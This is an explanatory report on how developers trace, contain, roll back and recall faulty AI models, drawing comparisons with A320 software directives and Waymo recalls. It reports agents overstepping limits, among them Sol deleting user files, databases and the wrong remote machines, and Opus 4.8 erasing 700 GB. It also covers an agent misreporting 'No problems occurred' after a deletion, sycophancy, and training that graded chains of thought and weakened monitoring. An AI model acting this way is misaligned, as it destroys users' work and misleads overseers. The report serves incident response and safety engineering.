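A model's *lineage* is the record of the models and data that went into it. Engineers who know which model is faulty search its lineage backwards for the cause, then search forwards for every other model that inherited that cause. In OpenAI's case, the backward search led to the Nerdy reward. A forward search leads to GPT-5.5 and to any model trained on a goblin-prone model's answers.

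Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought (CoT). If training grades that reasoning, the model may learn to write what scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the chains of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it noticed the earlier error.

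A developer that records the training code version for every run can look up which models a bug affected. If a bug was in the code from 1 February to 20 March, engineers can list the runs from that period, the snapshots each run produced, the products that serve those snapshots, and any later models trained on the snapshots' answers. To find out what the bug did, they still have to compare the affected models with unaffected ones.

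Without such records, researchers can infer part of the family tree from the models' behaviour. A model assigns unusually high probability to its own training examples, and models fine-tuned from it inherit some of this tendency. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method that measures the probability each model assigns to those examples and can work out which model came from which without access to the weights. The researchers tested it on 25 family trees.

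A model can also inherit traits by training on another model's answers, which is called *distillation*. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 12 models that various groups later built from those two. On each of two sets of test questions, all 14 showed signs of R1's influence when compared with the base models from before distillation. The influence survived further training, so a developer looking for an inherited fault should check descendants that other groups have retrained.

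## Limiting the harm and returning to an earlier version

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the ways a developer can restrict a harmful model into five kinds. They all require the developer to control access to the model, so they don't work on copies that other people run. AI companies now use all five.

| Kind of correction | What the developer restricts | Recent use |
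|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Who has access, through lists of blocked or approved users | OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, open only to approved organisations |
| Limits on frequency | How many prompts, tool calls, users or connected applications there can be | Rate limits on commercial APIs, mostly to ration computing power |
| Limits on features | What the model can do, such as read long texts, act alone or give unfiltered answers | The classifiers that stop GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised actions |
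| Limits on use cases | Which tasks and tools the model may be used for | The limits on files and network access in OpenAI's Codex |
| Shutdown | All access | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

A company can restrict who has access to a model while loosening its safeguards. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the organisations approved for the preview could also get versions of the models with relaxed safeguards.

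A crude limit can reduce harmful behaviour before its cause is fully understood. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted users and told a journalist that it loved him. This kind of behaviour happened mostly in long conversations, so within days Microsoft capped each conversation at five questions. It didn't have to retrain the model, but people with good reasons for long conversations could no longer have them.

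### Fast measures and what they break

The next table puts eight practical measures in rough order of speed, assuming that the developer built the controls in advance.

| Measure | Time to take effect | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switch | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature, including people it wasn't harming |
| Account block | Minutes | Innocent users lose access if the developer blocks the wrong accounts |
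| Rate limit | Minutes | Heavy users have to wait, and each remaining use is as risky as before |
| Fallback to another model | Minutes, if the other model is already running | Users get different and often weaker answers |
| Prompt patch | Minutes to hours | Answers on unrelated topics may change, and a fault in the weights stays there |
| Output filter | Hours for a new threshold, days or more for a retrained filter | The filter blocks some harmless answers |
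| Rollback | Minutes to a day | Everyone loses the improvements made since the old version |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off, weeks or months to replace | Products that depend on the model stop working |

In the harm formula given earlier, switches, blocks and rate limits reduce the exposure (N), while patches, filters and fallback models reduce the excess harm per use (d). An account block suits misuse by a few people, but it would have done nothing about GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the users weren't at fault. Rate limits suit agents, which can do a lot of damage in a minute.

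Filters can block many harmless answers. Suppose a service handles one billion messages a day and gives harmful answers to 10,000 of them. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would block 9,000 harmful answers and about a million harmless ones. That would be reasonable if the harmful answers were recipes for a weapon, but not if they were flattery.

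Shutting a model down can itself hurt people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and customers agree in their contract on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. In one of their imagined incidents, a company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. In another, attackers are getting past the model's filters so quickly that the company shuts out approved customers as well, because the attackers could break into their accounts.

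A fallback model can also cause an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files that AI agents had left behind. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and moved it to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran a test of the script and erased 700 GB of data, including a week's work. Nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the mistake, but it would have been safer to pause the task, or remove the ability to delete files, before Opus 4.8 took over halfway through.

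### What a fast rollback requires

A rollback is quick only if the old version is still loaded on some servers. During a staged release it is, so going back from the 10% stage means moving a tenth of the traffic. After a full release, engineers have to load the old weights again, and they can't empty every server at once. If they can spare a share s of the servers at a time, and each batch takes t hours to empty, load and check, the whole rollback takes

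T = t / s

hours. With half an hour per batch and 10% of the servers to spare, that is five hours. With half the servers to spare, as there might be late at night, it is one hour. A developer that keeps a full second set of servers running the old version can switch in minutes, but pays for twice the hardware. Keeping the second set only for the first few days after a release costs less.

The old version also needs some extra capacity after the switch. Servers store the results of processing each conversation so far, so that they don't have to repeat the work for every new message. A different model can't use those results, so it has to process every open conversation from the start.

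Stored data can also make a rollback harder. If the new version saves users' memories as structured records and the old one expects plain text, the old version may ignore or misread them after a rollback. Engineers can avoid this by making the change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second release is faulty, the first can still read everything. An old model will also call tools using their old names and formats, so the developer should keep the old tool interface running until it no longer expects to roll back.

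Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, built such checks into an upgrade system for robots and tested it in simulation. Before activating a new skill, the system checks that existing software can still call it, that safety rules still constrain it, that it behaves acceptably, and that rollback and emergency stops still work. Robots that accepted every upgrade unchecked completed 72.9% of their tasks, but by the sixth round of upgrades 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, robots completed 67.4% and had no unsafe activations. When a skill's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded 79.8% of the time.

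About one rollback in five failed, even though the system was designed for rollback, so developers have good reason to rehearse. A developer whose servers are divided into cells can return one cell to the previous configuration when traffic is low, time the change, check that memories and tools still work, and then switch the cell back to the current configuration.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

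In July 2026 OpenAI faced a fault whose damage could not be repaired by returning to an earlier version of the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the company released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Users soon reported that Sol, its most powerful version, had deleted their data while working as a programming agent. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost nearly all the files on a Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the database behind a live product. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which Sol wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish, another developer, had backups and lost little.

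Before the release, OpenAI warned in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that Sol tended to treat any action as allowed unless the user had clearly forbidden it (李, 2026, *大模型安全拉响警报*). In one test, a user asked Sol to delete three remote computers numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted numbers 5, 6 and 7 and stopped the programs running on them. Afterwards it admitted that unsaved work on number 6 might be lost.

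Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces an explanation that Codex team lead Thibault Sottiaux had given by 16 July. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both its sandbox and its automatic review of risky actions. The variable HOME holds the location of a user's personal folder. Sol tried to point it at a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

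OpenAI didn't go back to GPT-5.5. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as promising a new developer message (instructions the model receives before the user's), a push towards safer permission settings and more safeguards in the software around the model. Sottiaux said accidental file deletions were extremely rare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI had found a "handful" of cases. Neither description gives a rate, which would also require knowing the number of full-access sessions.

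OpenAI made further fixes over the next few weeks. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August, Codex checked the target of every deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had closed off a way of turning on full access by accident. An unsigned digest, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI also trained its models against destructive commands.

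The sandbox was probably the best protection. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (20 July 2026) found that none of the reported deletions had happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts in place. Checking commands is weaker, because an agent can delete a file in many ways. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a filter for the usual deletion command, rm, misses deletions done through Python. A sandbox blocks the change to the file itself, whichever command the agent uses. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces the user's limits on files and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows.

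Safety instructions can also introduce a fault. On 4 August a Codex user on Windows asked the agent to audit its earlier sessions, and it deleted the user's home folder. Daniel Vaughan's *Data as Code* (2026) traces the deletion to Codex's safety instructions, which contained a destructive command as text. Codex had saved the instructions in a session file, and a command-line program then ran part of that file as code. Rolling back the instructions would not have removed them from session files already on users' computers.

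### Going back or repairing the new version

Returning to an older model would not have ended the deletions, because older models had caused similar ones. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a misplaced backslash in a clean-up script that wiped a user's drive. In a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 reported losing 700 GB after asking it to delete unnecessary files in one project folder. These single reports don't show how often each model made such mistakes. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol strayed from users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, so a rollback would probably have helped somewhat.

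Newer models still have this problem. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger complained that GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, and that this had cost more than $10,000.

A developer can often return to the earlier version at once and release a corrected version later. Suppose a service handles one billion messages a day. The faulty version causes 30,000 harms a day, and the earlier version causes 10,000. A corrected version will be ready in seven days and will cause 5,000 a day.

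| Choice | Harms over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty version until the corrected one is ready | 325,000 |
| Go back to the old version and stay there | 300,000 |
| Go back, then release the corrected version | 185,000 |

Rolling back is less useful the worse the old version is or the faster the new one can be fixed. If engineers can remove one bad line from a prompt in an hour, a rollback that takes a day is pointless. Repairing the new version is also better when attackers have since learned about a security hole in the old one, or when the old one can't read data that users created after the update. But the repaired version is a new configuration that, unlike the old one, hasn't served the public, so it needs its own canary release.

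The version just before the faulty one is the easiest to restore, but it may have most of the same fault, as OpenAI found when it went back to the late-March GPT-4o. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, shows how small losses can add up unnoticed. If each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last on some safety test, ten updates that all pass can leave the system ten points worse. Lonkar proposes comparing each update with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. The developer then has a version to return to whose behaviour it has measured repeatedly. Lonkar tested the statistics in simulation, not on a working agent.

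### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback changes how the system acts from then on. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. Engineers can always reset what the agent knows by cutting its context back to an earlier point. They can undo a change in the world only if another action reverses it, so they can change a file's name back but can't undo an email that somebody has read.

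Deleted files can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. An agent's own account of the damage isn't reliable, so the investigator needs a record from the computer's file system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

**Messages** that have been sent can only be followed by a correction. The recipient may already have acted on the original or forwarded it, and the developer has no list of the people it was forwarded to.

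**Stored memories** stay in users' accounts, and the restored version reads them. Engineers can delete the memories stored under the faulty configuration's identifier, but this can miss some, because a sound version may have summarised a faulty memory into a new one stored under its own identifier. To find these, the system would also have to record which earlier memories each new one came from.

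Code that the faulty version wrote may already be part of a customer's product. If the agent adds its configuration identifier to each change it saves, the customer can find those changes. Removing them can break code that other programmers have built on top of them, so somebody has to review each one first.

**Training data** takes the longest to clean up. Once a later model has learned from the faulty version's answers, deleting those answers doesn't fix that model until the developer trains it again. OpenAI's goblin problem spread to GPT-5.5 through such answers.

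### Snapshots and undo for agents

Before an agent acts, the software must save the information it will need to reverse the action, such as a file's old contents or a payment's reference number. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Undoing effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still.

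One approach is to take a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the agent's working environment, after every step. Copying everything each time is slow, so *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that uses copy-on-write, in which the computer copies a piece of data only when the agent changes it. The researchers recorded the steps of an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna on nine system administration tasks, then replayed the same steps with each method so that random variation in the model's answers couldn't affect the comparison. Planarian added 1% to the running time, while full copies added 20%. Planarian's raw snapshot and rollback times were 89% shorter. Most of these tasks changed few files, which favours copy-on-write.

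A snapshot restores only the data it covers. A snapshot of Shumer's Mac would have saved the files, but the database behind Lemos's product may well have been on another machine. Restoring a whole computer at 3 p.m. to its 2 p.m. state also removes whatever its owner wrote in that hour.

Another approach prepares a *compensating action* to undo each step. If an agent books a flight, books a hotel and charges a card, and the task then fails, it refunds the card, cancels the hotel and cancels the flight, in that order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. In STRATUS, an undo agent records every action and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* argues that people can check such an undo path only after the agent has acted, and favours assessing how reversible an action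 is before the agent takes it. A model that misunderstood the task may also write a bad compensating action, and cancelling a flight can still incur a fee.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested that kind of advance check. They rated the reversibility of 536 tools on a five-level scale, with rules that take account of what the agent asks the tool to do. A guard then pauses the agent for approval before actions that are hard to undo. In 2,158 recorded runs, 29 contained a successful attack that the researchers could trace to a particular action, and the guard stopped that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which distinguishes only between reading and writing, stopped 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard made nine more approval requests than the simpler rule.

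The ratings are less certain. They disagreed with the labels supplied with the tools in 118 of 481 cases. A reviewer working with AI help gave 148 ratings, and only 75 matched the researchers' ratings. Waghmare and Sufi also tried to recover deleted or changed work in files, databases, web browsers and the version-control program Git. Success depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since, so whether a tool is reversible may change over time.

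A developer can let an agent make reversible changes freely and take a snapshot before each one. For irreversible actions, the developer can require approval or add a delay. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, for example, leaves time to cancel them.

### Users who want the old version back

Withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer people have used it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products rely on it. They note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it.

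People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Users protested on Reddit and elsewhere. Some had built their work around the old models, and others described losing a friend or a source of comfort. A day later Altman said GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers, and it was back on their menu within a week. He called the sudden removal of models that people depended on a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In mid-August OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal, and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

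This was a product decision, not an emergency response, but it shows what an emergency withdrawal would involve. GPT-4o's readiness to validate people made it dangerous for some of them and was probably part of what others missed. A loud protest is therefore weak evidence that a model was good for its users. It is also weak evidence of harm, since many of the complaints were about ordinary work. Bringing the model back only for subscribers satisfied many of the protesters and kept exposure far below its earlier level, though the people most attached to it were probably among those who paid.

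A developer can make withdrawal less painful for users by running both versions for some weeks, telling users the withdrawal date, and letting them keep their conversations. It should be cautious about passing their saved memories to the new model, since a faulty version may have written some of them. If the old version is causing serious harm, there is no time for an overlap, and the developer can instead remove it for new conversations first, explain why, and direct people in distress to human help.

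OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

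## Correcting copies that other organisations run

A developer can roll back only the servers it controls. Aircraft makers have the same problem with aircraft they have sold, so they send out service bulletins. The bulletins are only advice, but if an aircraft is unsafe, the regulator can order the work with an *airworthiness directive*. Both kinds of notice identify the affected aircraft, and urgent ones set a deadline.

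In the United States, a bulletin is optional for private owners even if the maker prints "Mandatory" on it in red, according to *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023), a fact sheet from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It becomes binding when the FAA includes it in a directive. The fact sheet describes a Cessna with faulty fuel gauges that ran out of fuel and crashed in July 2017, though both people on board survived. The maker had called for the gauges to be checked within 100 flying hours and every 12 months after that, but the aircraft's logbooks contained no evidence of these checks.

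Under the US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an aircraft owner who ignores a directive breaks the law on every flight. Owners of modified aircraft must still comply, and if the modification gets in the way of the repair, they must ask the FAA to approve another method. The FAA sends emergency directives straight to registered owners and operators, and these take effect at once, according to its *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

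### The A320 in November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air without a command from the pilots and lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 22 suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. Investigators sent the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, to the manufacturer in France. Airbus (2025) then announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on.

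One event is too few for the comparisons of rates described earlier. Airbus instead looked for a mechanism, and found a weakness in one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Regulators acted on that possibility, although they described the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident.

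Airbus sent its alert to airlines on 28 November, 29 days after the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) sorted the aircraft into two groups. Group 1 aircraft had the affected computer and one of the configurations in Airbus's alert, and airlines had to correct them before their next flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. Airlines could still fly each uncorrected aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop. Group 2 was every other aircraft of the same models. These needed no work, but airlines could not convert them into Group 1 aircraft.

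Whether an aircraft could keep the L104 software depended on its configuration. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) covered newer A320-family jets (the "neo" models) with L104, but older jets with L104 only if they also had upturned wingtips called sharklets or a certain setting that reduces the load on the wings. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 were in Group 1. Each of those 550 needed three hours of work, for a total labour cost of $140,250. The FAA had no figure for the cost of parts.

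Airlines took time to work out which aircraft were affected. ch-aviation (2025) reported that American Airlines first counted about 340, then cut the number to 209 after Airbus clarified the list. Airbus revised its alert twice by the end of 29 November. Wrongly leaving an aircraft off the list is worse than losing a few hours of flying by wrongly including one, because the omitted aircraft keeps flying with the fault.

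Accounts of the repair also differed. The press described a return to earlier software, but EASA's directive told airlines to "replace or modify" each affected computer. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a note to a mailing list, the safety engineer Ladkin (2025) wondered whether the two versions had different hardware. Airbus's alert, which explains the difference, called for "reversion" to the previous version, L103+. Where the computer and the aircraft both allowed it, mechanics loaded the old software and then checked the part number. Otherwise they swapped both computers for units that already had the old software. The directive left these steps to the alert, which Airbus had marked confidential, so even an expert couldn't tell from the public order what mechanics had to do.

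By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to correct out of about 6,000 potentially affected worldwide. Disruption varied by airline, with the Colombian airline Avianca stopping ticket sales until 8 December while United had only six affected aircraft, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive*. The work went quickly in large part because an approved older version existed and mechanics could install it in a few hours. But reverting removed L104, which Airbus had introduced as part of a safety improvement programme.

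The first directive was also too narrow. It named L103+ as the only acceptable replacement, which excluded newer computers without the fault. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced it. The new order lists affected computers by part number and accepts later ones that Airbus approves and that aren't on the list. It also accepts the method in three ordinary service bulletins that Airbus published on 17 December, almost three weeks after the emergency. An AI developer that tells customers to move to one snapshot will have the same problem when that snapshot is retired.

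### Driving software recalled by version

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has complete control over its copies of the software. It files its recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles. Each recall identifies software by its release date or operating limits, and Waymo sends the correction to its cars without returning them to a factory.

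| Fault | Vehicles | Software or system recalled | Correction complete | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the path of a towed vehicle | 444 | Before the 20 December 2023 release | 12 January 2024 | 13 February 2024 |
| Failing to avoid poles | 672 | Before the 29 May 2024 release, with maps from before 4 June | 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 |
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Before the 7 November 2024 release | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
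| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | From the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Before the new operating limits of 20 April 2026 | Limits the same day, final repair still in development at filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Entering motorway construction zones | 3,871 | Cars capable of driverless motorway trips | 29 June 2026 | 2 July 2026 |

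The fleet grew almost ninefold over this period, but the corrections did not take longer. Waymo finished the first two recalls within 23 and 8 days of the corrected software's release (NHTSA, 2024; NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). The gates and chains update took seven weeks to reach 1,212 cars, while the school bus update reached 3,067 in 12 days. The pace seems to depend more on how carefully Waymo stages a release than on the number of cars.

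The school bus fault began with Waymo's August release, which changed how its cars predicted what others on the road would do. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With both in place, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October, and the correction went out between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The last citation came on 14 November, while the update was still going out.

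On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. The same day, before it had a repair, Waymo barred its cars from places and weather conditions where this was likely to happen again, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Restrictions can be lifted too early. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo limited motorway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted motorway trips again until it understood the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and resuming motorway trips on 25 June. The table's completion dates therefore show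 when a correction reached every car, but not whether it worked.

Recalls often came after the fault had been fixed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo corrected the gates and chains fault by December 2024 but decided on a recall only in May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations. It didn't need to notify any owners, because it owns all the cars and knows which software each one runs. An AI company that serves a model only from its own machines is in the same position, but it has less control once other organisations choose the version, run the servers or hold the weights.

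### What a notice for an AI model needs

An AI developer could adapt most of Airbus's alert and the directives that enforced it. The last column below gives a suggested version for an invented fault, in which a model with access to a user's computer deletes the wrong files.

| Part of the notice | Airbus A320 | Faulty AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Software L104, by part number | Snapshot name and the digest of its weights |
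| Conditions | On older jets, only with sharklets or the load setting | Only with permission to delete files |
| How to check | Read the part number from the computer | Compare the file's digest with the published one |
| Repair | Load L103+ or swap the computers | Move to a sound snapshot, or remove the permission |
| Deadline | Before the next flight | Before the agent's next task |
| Temporary exception | Three flights without passengers | Tests on a machine with no real data |
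| New copies | Don't convert unaffected aircraft | Don't fine-tune from the faulty snapshot |
| Report back | Within a week of the work | The same, with the number of installations corrected |

A notice is easier to follow if it states the conditions under which the problem occurs. If the problem is agents deleting files, for example, companies whose agents can delete files need to act, but a company that uses the model only to summarise documents can ignore the notice.

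### Pinned customers and partner clouds

Customers who pin their product to an old snapshot are the easiest to reach, because the developer still runs the model and has exposure records showing who uses which version. Pinning protects these customers from a faulty new release, but also makes them miss repairs. The developer can't safely switch them to a corrected model without warning, because they may have tested their product only with the old one. Adding a filter in front of the old snapshot is less disruptive, but it still changes a configuration that the customer expects to stay the same.

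The developer can instead announce a date after which it will refuse requests for the snapshot. Some software companies first schedule *brownouts*, short planned failures of the old version that alert customers who haven't read their email. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the right to take these steps into contracts in advance. Without such a term, a customer that has promised its own clients uninterrupted service has good reason to object.

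When a model runs on a partner's cloud, the developer has to work through that partner to correct it. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models this way, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's. The cloud company manages the customer accounts, so the developer may not know who is using a faulty version. Microsoft has set its own retirement dates for OpenAI models and has let customers choose whether their installation upgrades automatically. Customers who decline keep the old version until it retires, and then their installation stops working.

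The same model can also have different faults on different clouds. Anthropic reported that a routing error, one of its 2025 bugs, never affected more than 0.18% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, compared with a peak of 16% on Anthropic's own. A notice that named only the model would have worried Amazon's customers for little reason. The developer should therefore name the platform as well, and agree beforehand that the partner will apply an urgent correction within a set number of hours and report when it has finished. O'Brien and colleagues also advise particular care where a partner holds the weights, since the developer then can't enforce a shutdown alone.

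### Fine-tuned versions

A customer who fine-tunes a faulty model gets a new model that may have the same fault. If customers fine-tune on the developer's service, the developer has a record of each new model's parent and can list every model descended from the faulty one. Correcting these models is harder. Many consist of the original weights and an *adapter*, a small file of changes trained to work with those weights. An adapter may work badly with corrected weights, so the customer usually has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

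Repeating the fine-tuning on a corrected model can also undo the correction. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful training examples, for less than $0.20. Even harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. A sensible default, based on the aviation rule on modified aircraft, is to treat every descendant of the faulty model as affected until its owner shows otherwise, which the owner could do by running test cases supplied with the notice.

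If customers fine-tune a published model on their own machines, the developer depends on public records to find the resulting models. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from and uses this to build a family tree. Naming it is optional, and uploaders can get it wrong. In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found most models so poorly documented that they could map only part of the site directly. They proposed inferring some of the missing links from the weights and from common training habits.

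In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the recorded family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Over successive generations, model descriptions tended to become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent model's terms. A developer therefore can't rely on a licence condition, such as a duty to install safety corrections, to reach a model's grandchildren.

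These records also miss copies that companies never upload. The methods described earlier for inferring lineage from behaviour could identify some undeclared descendants, but only among models that the developer can query.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can correct only the copy it hosts itself. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic answers. Other people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them, so the model was still available, and Microsoft had no list of who had it.

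The developer can still publish a notice and a corrected model, and ask hosting sites to put a warning on the old one and its known descendants. Suppose the notice reaches the operators responsible for a share r of all use, and a share c of that use moves to the corrected version. The fraction of the harm that continues is

1 − rc

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.75, 40% of the harm continues. Within three days, airlines had corrected more than 98% of the potentially affected A320s, partly because regulators knew who owned the aircraft and could ground them.

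The developer should contact the largest hosts first, because the amount of use matters more than the number of copies. If a model has 5,000 running copies but ten hosting companies handle 70% of its use, those ten can remove up to 70% of the harm by updating, even though 99.8% of the copies stay as they were. This works for accidental faults, which most operators want to fix, but not against a criminal who keeps the old version because of what it can do.

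### The argument over open weights

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model can become more dangerous after release without its weights changing, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. A company that serves the model itself can respond by adding limits, but the publisher of a downloadable model has to judge at release whether it will be safe, even in uses that nobody has invented yet.

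A user who holds a model's weights can keep running it after the provider withdraws it. Without the weights, people who relied on GPT-4o lost it in February 2026 whether or not it had harmed them, and customers of Fable 5 lost access that June because of a government order. A hospital or laboratory that has spent months testing one downloaded version can go on using it for years, and researchers can rerun that version long afterwards to check whether it caused a particular harm.

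Open weights also limit some accidents. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o spread so fast because one company could change the product for everyone. A downloaded model changes only when its owner changes it, so a bad update spreads more slowly and some owners will hear about the fault before they install it. Repairs also spread more slowly, so whether the delay helps overall depends on whether new versions are more often worse or better than the old ones.

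Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. If the danger is a fault such as flattery or bad medical advice, owners have reason to install a correction, so losing the ability to force it on them matters relatively little. If the danger is that the model helps someone make a weapon, the correction has to be installed by the person it is meant to stop. Supporters of open release reply that models should be judged by the risk they add, which is small if equally capable models are already available. That is a good reason to publish a model that adds little risk, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable model of its time. Judging models by added risk also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else.

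Developers can do some of the work of a recall before they publish a model's weights. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk level. A developer can also serve a model from its own machines for several months first. This gives ordinary faults time to appear while a rollback is still possible, although people may find new ways to use the model later.

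## Who decides on a withdrawal and who must be told

A developer that still controls its model can withdraw it quickly only if somebody has the authority to give the order. An engineer who sees an alarm at 3 a.m. may know that complaints have risen but not why, while the executives who could approve a shutdown are asleep. If the company hasn't decided in advance who may act and on what evidence, finding someone to make the decision delays containment.

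Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the fault is real, and that acting now instead of waiting for more evidence would prevent a harm L if it is real. If the fault is real with probability p, the team should act when

p > C / L

Suppose approval takes six hours, and a real fault would harm 1,000 people in that time. If the company considers a needless rollback as bad as harming 200 people, staff should roll back without waiting for approval once they think the fault is at least 20% likely. Turning off one tool might be only as bad as harming 10 people, so a 1% chance is enough. If the suspected fault is a habit of mentioning goblins, waiting does almost no harm and no emergency measure is worthwhile.

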